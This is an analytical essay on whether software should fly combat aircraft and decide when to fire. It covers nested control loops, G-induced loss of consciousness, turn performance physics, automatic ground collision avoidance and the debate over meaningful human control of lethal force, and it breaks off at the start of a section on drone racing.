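# Human limits, autonomous combat aircraft and meaningful human control

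## The argument from human limits and the control loops of a combat aircraft

For most of the history of military flying, one or two people sat inside a combat aircraft, flew it and decided when to fire. Engineers and air force officers have long been tempted to remove the crew because pilots lose consciousness in a hard enough turn, when too little blood reaches the brain, and because even an alert pilot takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal. Some writers conclude that software should fly combat aircraft, and some of those add that it should also decide when to shoot. Their opponents reply that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, though they disagree among themselves about what the phrase requires.

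Who sits in the aircraft, who flies it and who decides to fire are separate questions, and much confusion comes from treating the answer to one as the answer to all three. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, has nobody on board, but people still flew it and fired its weapons over Afghanistan. Its crews had full control of it by satellite link, Rebecca Grant wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2014.

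### Four loops

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A combat aircraft has several nested loops running at different speeds, and each outer loop sets the goal for the one inside it. For example, a pilot who has decided to attack a particular aircraft picks a way to get behind it, pulls into a turn to get there, and relies on a computer to keep their own aircraft steady through the turn.

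| Loop | What happens in one cycle | Rough time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising | Sensors register a small drift of the nose or wings, and the control surfaces move to cancel it | Hundredths of a second |
| Manoeuvring | Pilot or software compares the flight path with the wanted one and changes the turn, climb or thrust | Tenths of a second to a few seconds |
| Choosing tactics | Pilot or software picks a plan: press the attack, break away, help a wingman | Seconds to minutes |
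| Engagement decision | Someone or something settles on using a weapon against a particular target or class of targets | Under a second to hours |

These figures are orders of magnitude. The first is well supported by the X-29, an experimental jet of the 1980s whose computers, according to NASA, sent the control surfaces up to 40 commands a second, or one every 25 milliseconds. The engagement decision has no fixed timescale. A pilot in a gun fight may have a fraction of a second to fire. The people who launch a Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars and dives into them, have nothing to do after the launch, according to *AI, autonomy, and airpower* (Pashakhanlou, 2019), so they make their decision before the drone has found any target.

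### The loop that people have already left

Pilots once stabilised aircraft by hand. Tomayko (2023), in a history of NASA's work on computerised flight control, describes how the Wright brothers first tried to build gliders that stayed level by themselves, then gave up some of that stability and relied on the pilot to compensate. The resulting Flyer was very unstable in pitch (nose up or down). It took constant concentration to fly, and its longest flight lasted 59 seconds.

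Stability makes an aircraft easier to fly but limits its performance. A conventional aircraft balances the lift of its wing with a downward load on its tail, which adds drag. A stable aircraft also tends to return to straight and level flight, which makes it harder to turn quickly. Fighter designers therefore had good reasons to want an unstable airframe, provided something could hold it steady.

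A person could not make these corrections quickly enough. Suppose that any error in pitch doubles every tenth of a second (a figure chosen for ease of calculation, not taken from a real aircraft). After a delay of *d* seconds, the error has grown by a factor of 2^(*d*/0.1). A computer that issues a command every 0.025 seconds lets the error grow by about 19 per cent between corrections. A pilot who needs 0.25 seconds to begin correcting lets it grow nearly sixfold, and the correction then suits the error as it was 0.25 seconds earlier. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) observed that most of the dangerous jobs given to automatic controls involve systems that, left alone, diverge too violently for manual control.

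The enabling technology was fly-by-wire, in which electrical signals replace the rods and cables between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. On 25 May 1972 the NASA pilot Gary Krier took off in an F-8 fighter whose primary controls ran through an Apollo Guidance Computer, the type that flew on the lunar lander. According to Tomayko, designers of military aircraft were using only digital controls within ten years.

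The F-16 came out of the same decade. Its prototype had an unstable airframe and could not have kept up controlled flight without its four computers, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Outrageous Adolescence of the F-16*. The stick did not move; it measured the pressure of the pilot's hand and sent the reading to the computers. During a taxi test in January 1974, the test pilot Phil Oestricher misjudged how much roll he was commanding. The aircraft rocked so hard that part of the tail struck the runway, and he decided it was safer to take off. The dependence on computers killed several F-16 pilots in the early 1980s, when electrical faults in the flight control system caused them to fly into the ground. Engineers then added emergency power from the aircraft's battery and protection against voltage surges. The X-29 had even less margin for failure. NASA's historian Christian Gelzer told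 CNN that if all three of its computers had failed together, the aircraft would have broken up before the pilot could eject.

Pilots of modern fighters have been outside the aircraft's fastest control loop for about half a century. Software has since moved into the manoeuvring loop too. Pashakhanlou lists a system that takes over from an incapacitated pilot to avoid hitting the ground, and fighter software that keeps a pilot from putting the aircraft into an unrecoverable spin. The current dispute is about how much further software control should extend into the outer loops.

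### Who is aboard, who flies, who approves

An uninhabited aircraft has nobody on board, whether people or software control it. A remotely piloted aircraft is an uninhabited aircraft that a person flies over a data link. Scharre (2015) notes in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* that the US Air Force prefers this term for its Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks. In an autonomous aircraft, software carries out a stated task without a person directing each step.

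The word "stated" matters because writers use "autonomous" in two incompatible ways. Grant cites an Air Force Research Laboratory definition in which a fully autonomous aircraft takes goals from people, turns them into tasks and has authority to make all decisions. Pashakhanlou applies the term to one task at a time. In his usage, the Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone that flies itself to a place its operators have set, is autonomous in navigation, which has no bearing on whether any aircraft should pick its own targets. His usage is safer here because "autonomous aircraft", with no task named, can mean anything from a plane with an autopilot to a robot fighter.

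A second set of terms describes the person's role. Someone *in* the loop must approve each action, someone *on* the loop watches and can veto, and someone *out* of the loop cannot approve or veto an action in time. In Aerospace America, Caitlin Lee, Jesse Breau and Keeley Erhardt (an air power scholar, an F-16 pilot and a computer scientist) applied these terms to collaborative combat aircraft, the uninhabited jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. They wrote that a drone on passive surveillance might need only a person on the loop, while one with air-to-air missiles would need a person in the loop to approve the release of a weapon.

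Each of these labels applies to a particular loop, not to the whole aircraft. An F-16 pilot is out of the loop for stabilising the aircraft and, at the same moment, in the loop for firing. Brookings' *In the Loop* argues that the meaning of having people "in the loop" has long been changing as machines gain authority. An official assurance that a human will remain in the loop is therefore worth little unless someone specifies which loop and what the human can still refuse.

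### Boyd's cycle

Military writers usually discuss speed in terms of the OODA loop, a model of combat by John Boyd, the US Air Force officer who led the campaign for the light, agile fighter that became the F-16. The loop has four repeating steps: observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide and act. A side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding, so the opponent's actions no longer fit the situation and its confusion grows with each round. Pashakhanlou infers that if the faster cycle wins, automation will most likely defeat any human pilot in the end. This argument depends on speed being decisive, but software that misreads the situation reaches the wrong action sooner. Pashakhanlou himself limits the machine's growing lead in speed and accuracy to "non-complex environments". US Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in *Automation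 and the Future of Command and Control*, states that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and also requires experience and creative ability.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in order, the case for taking people out runs as follows.

1. The human body and nervous system limit what a pilot can do.
2. Those limits decide who wins fights in the air.
3. Machines lack the limits and can do the rest of the pilot's job.
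4. So people should leave the cockpit, and the flying.
5. So people should leave the engagement decision.

The last two premises are also conclusions, and each needs more support than the premise before it provides. Loss of consciousness is a reason only to take the pilot out of the aircraft, since a pilot in a ground station does not black out. The case for removing people from the flying as well has to rest on reaction time or the weakness of data links. Lee, Breau and Erhardt rule out remote piloting in a dogfight because even a brief break in the link could lose the mission. Premise 5 needs the further assumption that the decision to fire must be made on the same timescale as the turn.

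The fullest academic statement of the first four premises is Pashakhanlou's article in *Defence Studies*. He defines a pilot as a certified person who controls the flight of an aircraft from the cockpit or from a distance, and predicts "pilotless aerial vehicles" that have no such person. For premise 1 he cites fatigue, disorientation in cloud, the effects of altitude and high G (acceleration as a multiple of gravity), and a visual reaction time of 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. For premise 3 he cites the X-47B, an experimental US drone that landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refuelled in the air in 2015, and ALPHA, a program that repeatedly beat a retired Air Force colonel in a simulator. Apart from combat performance, he notes that training a fighter pilot to lead combat missions takes about five years and costs 3 to 11 million dollars, and that in 2017 the US Air Force had 27 per cent fewer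 fighter pilots than funded posts.

The weak point in Pashakhanlou's argument is his step from trend to outcome. He reasons several times that technology develops far faster than humans evolve, so machines will probably overtake pilots. But this difference in speed doesn't establish that machines will catch up on every part of the job, or when, and he does expect a long wait. He supports premise 5 only in part. He thinks software may come to distinguish soldiers from civilians as well as pilots do, at least where few civilians are present, and he proposes that in hard cases the aircraft should wait for human instruction. In his view, people may stay in the loop, "but they will not be pilots".

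Earlier versions of the case got their dates wrong. In *Teaching a New Dog Old Tricks*, Lieutenant Colonel John Flade (2000) predicted that by 2016 uninhabited combat aircraft would far surpass the Joint Strike Fighter, the crewed jet now in service as the F-35. Three years after that deadline, Pashakhanlou still described the Predator and Reaper as slow, hard to manoeuvre and without defences. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030*, traced similar forecasts of human obsolescence back to the 1960s. These missed dates are a reason to distrust the next one, but they are weaker evidence against premise 3, which depends on what current software can do in the air. Flade also wanted a human operator in control for the next ten to fifteen years, for the sake of judgement and "moral qualities".

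Premise 5 has a different origin, and its best-known early statement, Adams's (2001) *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, is a warning. Adams observed that nearly all war had taken place in "human space", the part of the world that human senses can take in. Radar began to change this by letting crews fire on enemies they saw only as marks on a screen. Later weapons such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun for shooting down incoming missiles, can search, track, fire and check the result without human help. Adams thought such machines were taking armies "where we may not want to go, but probably are unable to avoid". He suggested that future generations might regard tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines and not appropriate for people at all".

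This is a prediction about competition, and it would hold whether or not anyone thought the result was good. Michael Saxon wrote in 2015 that once one side has opted for full machine autonomy, a side that keeps people in its decisions might find its machines "hopelessly outmaneuvered and quickly destroyed". Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) bases advice on this prediction. It argues that a person who must approve each shot needs time to read the display and press the button, and that a country that insists on "the slow human brain" risks losing its next war. Yet the same article maintains that the human who installs a weapon's rules is the one who really decides. If so, people would still make the engagement decision, only earlier, and the dispute would be over whether a decision made that early still counts as control.

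The objection is that a machine cannot make the moral judgement that killing a person requires, and cannot be held responsible for the killing afterwards. People must therefore keep meaningful control over the decision to use lethal force, whether a person or a machine flies the aircraft.

The objection is to premise 5. Wendell Wallach, in IEET's *Terminating the Terminator*, bases it on the claim that machines lack discrimination and empathy and cannot be held responsible. An article from the Dakota Digital Academy places its "moral Rubicon" at the point where a weapon gains the power to decide to kill. Removing the pilot from the cockpit does not cross that line, and neither does letting a computer fly a tighter turn than a person could survive. Lee, Breau and Erhardt hold roughly this view. They expect software to take over the split-second manoeuvring in a dogfight but want a person to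 approve a missile launch.

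## What high acceleration does to a pilot, and what an empty cockpit gains

In a 9 G turn, a pilot's head, helmet and blood weigh nine times what they weigh on the ground. If the heart cannot lift enough blood to the brain, the pilot passes out, which aviation doctors call G-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC. This physiology is well established, but the performance gained by removing the pilot is much less certain, because wings, engines and missiles set limits of their own. People who want crews out of combat aircraft often argue straight from G-LOC to an empty jet that turns far harder than any pilot could bear.

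### How a pilot loses consciousness

Blood pressure gives a rough limit on the acceleration an unprotected person can tolerate. In someone sitting upright, the brain is about 30 centimetres above the heart. Blood pressure falls by ρ*gh* over a height *h*, where ρ is the density of blood (about 1,060 kilograms per cubic metre) and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. Over 30 centimetres this comes to about 23 millimetres of mercury. In a turn at *n* G the drop is *n* times as large. If the heart pumps at a peak pressure of 120 millimetres of mercury, almost no pressure is left at the brain by about 5 G. These are round textbook values, and people vary a good deal.

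The load also drives blood down into the legs and abdomen. Less of it returns to the heart, which then has less to pump, so the pressure at the brain falls further (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring*, 2026). Sensors in the arteries detect the falling pressure, and the body responds by speeding up the heart and tightening the blood vessels. But this response takes six to nine seconds (Behm, Lawson and Martin, *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers*, 2026), and a fighter can go from level flight to 9 G in a couple of seconds.

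Sight usually fails first. The pressure inside the eyeball is higher than the pressure around the brain, so blood needs more pressure to enter the eye. The pilot's view dims and loses colour (grey-out), often from the edges inwards, and then disappears (blackout), although the pilot may still be conscious. In a gradual pull the pilot can treat these symptoms as a warning and ease off, but Wang and colleagues note that in a sudden pull the warning may be very short or may not come at all.

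Some pilots enter an intermediate state, "almost loss of consciousness" or A-LOC, in which they are awake but can do little. *Enhanced Recovery of Aircrew from G Acceleration Induced Loss of Consciousness (G-LOC)* (Tripp, 2001) lists euphoria, apathy, dream-like states and an inability to answer radio calls that the pilot hears and wants to answer.

The brain can keep working for a few seconds after its blood supply fails. Whinnery and Forster (2013), in *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve*, measured how long this lasts. They used 888 episodes of G-LOC recorded between 1978 and 1992 in two American military centrifuges, which spin a seated person on the end of a long arm. The roughly 723 people involved were healthy, and most were fighter pilots. Investigators used video to time each episode from the start of the acceleration to when the person went limp, stared blankly or stopped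 responding.

Nobody lost consciousness in under 5 seconds. When the load rose by at least 1 G a second, people lost consciousness after 9.1 seconds on average, and faster rises did not shorten that time. Above 7 G, the mean stayed at about 9.7 seconds regardless of the load. When the load rose by 0.2 G a second or less, people lasted 74 seconds on average. The time may level off because, above some load, the brain gets too little blood to function and the pilot stays conscious only until the brain's reserve runs out. Alice Stoll's earlier curve, published in 1956 and based on 14 losses of consciousness, put the time at 2 to 5 seconds for loads above 5 G.

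The 9-second figure comes only from people who passed out, so it doesn't show how long a pilot can last at 9 G. Some of them were straining hard in protective suits, and others sat relaxed with no protection. A well-protected pilot may hold 9 G for much longer. The figures also suggest that a burst of very high G that ends within three or four seconds might make a pilot lose vision without passing out, though the highest load in the data was 11.7 G.

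### Waking up

Whinnery, Forster and Rogers (2014), in *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, measured how long people stayed unconscious in 760 episodes of blacking out under high acceleration. The average was 10.4 seconds, with a range of 1 to 38 seconds. People woke sooner when the acceleration fell quickly, after an average of 8.3 seconds if it fell by at least 1 G a second, compared with 13.6 seconds if it fell by less than 0.5 G a second.

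Conditions in the centrifuge were probably more favourable than in flight, because the operators stopped each run as soon as they saw the person pass out, while an aircraft may keep turning. Whinnery and colleagues also point out that a pilot who goes limp immediately stops straining, but remains under a load that was bearable only with straining.

These times exclude the confusion that follows, which Behm and colleagues put at about 16 seconds, with a range of 2 to 97. Tripp tested skills closer to flying. His volunteers tracked a moving target with a control while adding and subtracting, first in normal conditions and then before and after a G-LOC. He estimated that a pilot would need about 64 seconds to regain their previous decision-making ability. Earlier researchers had assumed that performance returned to normal after about 24 seconds.

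A jet fighter in a turning fight typically flies at 250 metres a second, which takes it 2.6 kilometres in 10.4 seconds and 16 kilometres in 64. If acceleration makes the pilot lose consciousness (G-LOC) while the nose is pointing down, the aircraft may crash before the pilot wakes. Tripp cites a survey of American pilots which found that a G-LOC in operational training had a one in three chance of ending in a death or the loss of the aircraft.

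There is some evidence that experience helps. In a study that Tripp describes, people went through G-LOC twice in a centrifuge, and their confusion lasted 12 seconds the first time and 3.5 seconds the second. They had presumably learned to recognise what had happened.

### How many pilots it happens to

Survey results vary because the questions differ. In surveys compiled by Wang and colleagues, 14.8 per cent of 809 British Royal Air Force aircrew reported at least one G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC), and 32.2 per cent reported an almost loss of consciousness (A-LOC). Among 594 Chinese aircrew, 8.2 per cent reported G-LOC, as did 9 per cent of 65 Australian fighter pilots, although 98 per cent of the Australians had had some trouble with their vision or thinking. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a British military survey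 with a broader question, in which 21.6 per cent of 403 pilots had experienced some alteration of consciousness under G.

These figures are all self-reported, and the true ones are likely to be higher because pilots often don't remember G-LOC. Tripp notes that pilots may also keep quiet for fear of being grounded, and Behm and colleagues describe outright denial as a known problem in such surveys. Still, these percentages cover whole careers. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that the US Air Force counted 12 G-LOC events in the 2019 fiscal year and eight in 2020. Several of the 2020 events happened in trainer aircraft.

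### How pilots get through 9 G

A relaxed person can tolerate about 5 G, but fighter pilots regularly go well beyond that with the help of a technique and some equipment.

Pilots resist high G with the anti-G straining manoeuvre. The pilot tenses the legs and trunk to keep blood from pooling there, takes a breath in less than a second, and then pushes out hard against a closed throat for three or four seconds before the next breath. This raises the pressure in the chest, which raises it in the arteries. Behm and colleagues report that the manoeuvre adds up to 4 G of tolerance when done properly, and that poor technique is the most common known factor in G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). The manoeuvre is hard work, and arterial pressure dips with every breath. In a survey of 78 US fast-jet pilots, 73 per cent admitted to at least one fault in their technique. For example, 42 per cent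 breathed too fast, and 44 per cent sometimes talked while under load.

The G-suit is the main piece of equipment. Its bladders inflate and squeeze the lower body, adding about 3 G of tolerance. Many air forces add pressure breathing, in which the mask forces air into the lungs, and the two together provide at least 4.6 G. But these gains do not simply add up, because pressure breathing does much the same thing to the chest as straining does. A pilot who is already straining well therefore gets little from it.

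Tilting the seat also helps, because it brings the brain closer to the level of the heart. Leaning the torso 60 degrees back from the vertical halves the height of the column of blood between them. In the research that Behm and colleagues review, people using suits and straining have tolerated up to 12 G in seats tilted more than 55 degrees. One mathematical model predicts 13 to 14 G at 75 degrees. Fighter designers have not gone that far. A pilot lying almost flat would have trouble looking behind, which is a serious handicap in a dogfight.

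The human limit on acceleration is somewhat flexible, and 9 G is a compromise. Behm and colleagues argue that new fighters are still limited to about 9 G because of the pilot, and that the airframes could take more. If they are right, removing the pilot should let the aircraft use performance it already has, or nearly has.

### What more G would buy

In a level turn at *n* G, the wings produce lift equal to *n* times the aircraft's weight. Part of that lift holds the aircraft up. The remainder, √(*n*² − 1) times the weight, pulls it round the turn. At a speed *v* this gives:

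turn rate = *g*√(*n*² − 1) / *v*

turn radius = *v*² / (*g*√(*n*² − 1))

| Turn | Degrees per second | Radius | Time to reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 G at 250 m/s | 20 | 712 m | 9.0 s |
| 15 G at 250 m/s | 34 | 426 m | 5.4 s |
| 15 G at 323 m/s | 26 | 709 m | 6.9 s |

The argument for an empty cockpit rests on the first two rows. At the same speed, the 15 G aircraft reverses course in 5.4 seconds instead of 9, and in a much smaller circle, so in a fight with guns it would soon be behind its opponent.

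The third row shows the result of keeping the same wing. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed. If an aircraft can pull at most 9 G at 250 metres a second before its wing stalls, it has to fly √(15/9) times as fast, or 323 metres a second, to pull 15 G. It then turns about 30 per cent faster, which is useful, but its turning radius barely changes. To match the second row, it needs about two-thirds more lift for its weight at the original speed, which requires either a larger wing, with more drag in level flight, or a much lighter aircraft.

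A hard turn also slows the aircraft. The drag from lift rises with the square of the lift, so at a given speed it is 2.8 times as large at 15 G as at 9 G. Suppose an aircraft's engine thrust equals its weight and just balances the drag in a 9 G turn, and four-fifths of that drag comes from lift. At 15 G the drag is about 2.4 times the thrust, and the aircraft loses about 14 metres per second of speed every second. It loses a good part of its speed before it has reversed course. An aircraft could therefore turn at 15 G only briefly, perhaps once, before it had to dive or fly straight to recover. Pilots already face this trade-off at 9 G, which most fighters cannot hold for long at altitude, whatever the pilot can withstand.

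The aircraft's structure also limits how hard it can turn. The wings of a ten-tonne aircraft carry 90 tonnes at 9 G and 150 tonnes at 15 G, and the fuel tanks, radar and weapon mounts must withstand the same increase. Stronger parts are heavier, and the added weight reduces range and turning performance. Leaving out the ejection seat, canopy and oxygen system saves some weight, but an uncrewed aircraft gets that saving even if it never makes a 15 G turn. Engine blades spin with very small clearances inside a casing that bends under load, and a fast turn puts a twisting force on the shaft and its bearings. An engine designed for a 9 G fighter could well need redesigning for a 15 G one.

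Missiles weaken the case further, since they have no pilot and little structure to protect. Suppose a modern short-range missile can pull 40 G, a plausible round number. In the last second before impact, a 9 G turn moves the target about 44 metres off its original path, and a 15 G turn moves it about 73 metres. The missile can move 196 metres sideways in the same second.

This comparison slightly understates the aircraft's chances, because the missile reacts late. A common rule of thumb is that a missile needs at least three times its target's acceleration to be sure of a hit. By that rule, it needs 27 G to hit a 9 G target, which is well within its limits, and 45 G to hit a 15 G target, which is not. The extra G could therefore save an aircraft from some missiles, especially one that has burned its fuel and is slowing down. The advantage might not last, because it is easier to build a more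 agile missile, which is small and makes a single one-way flight, than a more agile aircraft.

### Whether designers use the freedom

The uncrewed jets now flying partly test the claim that aircraft are limited to 9 G because of their pilots. They include Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, both prototypes for the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia, and the Turkish company Baykar builds the Kizilelma.

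Anduril has advertised a limit of 9 G for Fury, the design that became the YFQ-44A, which is the same as an F-16's limit. There appears to be no published G limit for the YFQ-42A, the MQ-28 or the Kizilelma. One manufacturer's figure is weak evidence, and air forces tend to keep the real limits of their aircraft secret. But it is some evidence against the view that engineers would build 15 G fighters if they could remove the pilot. The most likely reason for the 9 G limit is price. Air forces want these aircraft to carry sensors and missiles alongside crewed fighters, and to be cheap enough to buy in large numbers and to lose. A stronger wing and a specially built engine would raise the price and do little to help the aircraft carry sensors or missiles.

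Physics doesn't rule out a 12 or 15 G aircraft, and a future air force might still decide that one was worth paying for. For now, though, the main gains from an empty cockpit are that no pilot can be killed or captured and that the designer saves the weight and space of everything needed to keep a person alive.

### A remedy that keeps the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a cheaper way than removing pilots to prevent crashes when they lose consciousness. The software flies the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot fails to. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014.

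According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software continuously uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of its performance and a stored digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment when escape is still possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override it. The Air Force Test Center's *F-35 Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology* adds that the system first prompts the pilot to act, takes over if there is no response, and hands back control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

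The late trigger is important in a fighter because pilots on a low-level attack dive toward the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened early would get in their way.

Auto GCAS works without identifying why the pilot has failed to pull up, which is a considerable advantage because G-LOC is difficult to detect directly. Wang and colleagues describe a statistical model that used blood oxygen readings from the brain, among other data, to predict G-LOC in 124 students on a centrifuge. It was right about 65 per cent of the time, which is far too unreliable for triggering an automatic takeover of the controls.

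In 2020, Auto GCAS recovered two F-16s over Nevada after their pilots experienced G-LOC. In January, one pilot passed out at 15,800 feet, and the system engaged when the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground. In July, another passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system engaged at about 4,000. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that their own actions would have come too late. Their waking is slightly surprising, since the pull-up's 5 G is about what a relaxed person can stand and might have kept them unconscious.

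JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the latest public count, reporting on 2 December 2026 that the anti-crash system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The manufacturer's figure covers every cause, and pilots also fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, overloaded or staring at a target. The count leaves out an F-22 that, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, was upside down when the software activated.

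Thirteen lives in twelve years is a substantial number because fighter fleets are small, and hitting the ground was the main cause of death among their pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, though this is the developer's estimate of its own product. Mapes, who campaigned for the system within the Air Force, calculated that every dollar spent on it would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft, according to Air Combat Command.

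Many fighters still fly without Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which made the software hard to fit. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) recounts that on 8 December 2025 one of their pilots lost consciousness in a high-G manoeuvre and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. It also attributes two fatal Taiwanese crashes, in 2020 and 2022, to G-induced loss of consciousness. The US Navy is only now starting to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

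Auto GCAS takes over the flying for a few seconds and does not change who makes decisions about weapons. It cannot protect an unconscious pilot from an enemy. Someone who passes out in a dogfight is helpless for ten seconds and confused for longer, which gives a competent opponent enough time to attack. The G-LOC argument therefore still holds for fights that depend on sustained loads beyond what a protected pilot can bear. An uncrewed aircraft has an advantage in those fights, provided that its buyer has paid for a wing and engine that can sustain such loads.

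Loss of consciousness under high acceleration (G-LOC) is a reason to take the pilot out of the aircraft, but not a reason to let software fly it or decide whether to fire.

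## How fast pilots see, react and decide

Removing the pilot's quarter-second reaction delay would help an aircraft considerably in a gun fight but hardly at all in a fight with long-range missiles. Missiles now account for nearly all air-to-air kills, so reaction time is a weaker argument for automation than it first appears. Limits on what pilots notice and how quickly they make sense of it are more serious, and are a better argument for automation.

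### Reacting, choosing and judging

The reaction time cited for pilots is usually the time they take to respond to a simple, expected signal, for example by pressing a button when a lamp lights. Byrnes (2014), in *Nightfall*, puts the average at 200 to 300 milliseconds.

People take longer to react when they must choose among several responses. Laboratory experiments since the 1950s have found that each doubling of the number of possible signals adds a roughly constant delay, often about 150 milliseconds for people new to the task. At that rate, someone who needs 250 milliseconds when only one signal is possible would need about 700 with eight. Practice reduces the added delay. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) cites an average delay of 220 milliseconds for expert drone pilots, who steer continuously around a course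 they know.

There is no standard figure for how long a pilot takes to judge an unclear situation. The pilot may have to work out whether a radar contact is hostile, whether its crew has noticed them, and whether attacking is worth the risk. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, gives one example from combat. On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, the US Navy pilot Mark Fox was on his way to bomb an Iraqi airfield when the crew of a radar plane warned him of two MiG-21s 28 kilometres ahead. The two formations were closing at just over 600 metres a second and would have met in 45 seconds. Within 20 seconds, Fox and another pilot had each destroyed a MiG.

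Having more time does not guarantee good judgement. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters to identify them but mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, an error that quicker reactions would not have prevented. They shot both down, killing 26 people.

### What pilots fail to see

A pilot's reaction time starts only when they notice something, and the human eye is poorly suited to searching the sky. It sees fine detail only in a cone about 2 degrees wide. In good conditions, a pilot looking straight at a fighter may see it from 19 kilometres or more, but a search area 90 degrees wide and 20 degrees high holds about 450 of these cones. Stillion therefore puts the chance of spotting an aircraft 7 nautical miles (13 kilometres) away at 1 in 450 per glance. At 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres), where peripheral vision can pick it up, the chance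 is about 1 in 5. Pilots must also watch their instruments, so they have time for perhaps 20 glances a minute. An empty sky makes aircraft even harder to spot, because eyes with nothing distant to look at tend to relax and focus about 3 metres away.

At a closing speed of 600 metres a second, a pilot who first sees an opponent at 2 nautical miles has about 6 seconds before they meet. A pilot who sees the opponent at 7 nautical miles has nearly 22 seconds. The later sighting leaves about 15 seconds less, which is 60 times as long as a quarter-second reaction.

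Attention narrows in a dogfight. Hitting a turning aircraft with a gun takes full concentration, so the attacker loses track of everyone else, and the longer the fight lasts, the more likely an unseen enemy is to attack. In the 1970s the US Air Force analysed 112 engagements from the Vietnam War and found that 80 per cent of the aircrew who were shot down had not known that an attack was coming. The figure covers only crews who were shot down, so it doesn't show how often unaware crews survived. The German ace Gerd Barkhorn, who had 302 victories, similarly estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of his victims had not suspected anything.

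Pilots also lose track of which way is up. The inner ear senses changes in rotation, so in a long, steady turn its signal fades within 10 to 20 seconds and the pilot feels level. Rolling out of the turn then feels like starting a turn the other way. In cloud or at night, a pilot who trusts these sensations may fly into the ground.

Overload is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 14 experienced F-16 pilots flew a simulated mission and reported growing mental effort as it went on. Measurements of their brain activity, heart rate and skin explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in the effort they reported. Such signals would therefore be a poor way for an aircraft to detect that its pilot needed help.

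Software has an advantage over pilots because it can monitor every sensor at once and does not tire. But better sensors and warnings also help pilots, as Fox's case shows.

### Byrnes's machine fighter

Byrnes, then a captain in the US Air Force, argued that machine speed would come to dominate air combat. He imagined a small, hard-to-detect uncrewed fighter called the FQ-X, full of fast graphics processors. It would evade the enemy's missiles, close to gun range and outmanoeuvre a crewed fighter. Once cleared to engage, it would fire an explosive round into a chosen spot, such as the first compressor stage of an engine. Two rounds would cost about 20 dollars, compared with about 300,000 dollars for a short-range missile. Byrnes thought a single FQ-X with a few hundred rounds could destroy an entire fleet.

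He chose guns because pilots regard that part of air combat as an art, whereas guided missiles already rely on automation. If software wins there, he reasoned, it will probably win the simpler parts too. He then applied the claim to the whole of Boyd's OODA loop: "Every step in OODA that we can do, they will do better." He argued that software takes in more sources at once, interprets them without human biases, and picks and flies a manoeuvre while making "millions of corrections" in the quarter of a second that a person needs to react.

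Critics had objected that machines would be weakest at orienting and deciding. One argued that nobody could fully trust a computer to decide whether to fire, because an enemy could easily jam or fake the information it relied on. Byrnes replied that this critic gave no technical details, and he cited a 2008 experiment at MIT in which software learned basic dogfighting manoeuvres by trial and error and then flew them in a laboratory. The flight path he reproduces is only a few metres across. The experiment is good evidence that software can learn to manoeuvre, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the software faced one known opponent and nobody was trying to deceive it.

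Physics also limits what the extra speed can do. A processor can make millions of calculations in a quarter of a second, but control surfaces cannot move that often. The X-29's computers sent about ten commands in that time. A cannon shell travelling at 1,000 metres a second takes half a second to cover 500 metres, roughly the longest effective range for an aircraft gun in the 1960s. If the target starts a 9 G turn as the gun fires, it moves 11 metres off its path before the shell arrives, and no computer can aim for a turn that hasn't started. At a range of 100 metres, the error is less than half a metre. The single well-placed round therefore needs a very short range or an unsuspecting opponent.

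The FQ-X also has to survive long enough to use its gun, and Byrnes relied on new materials that would hide it by bending radar waves around it. Without them, a missile could destroy the aircraft long before its quick reactions mattered, so his argument depends on stealth at least as much as on speed.

### Racing drones

Drone racing offers the cleanest comparison of machine and human speed because autonomous systems and human pilots fly similar four-rotor drones through the same gates. The human pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera.

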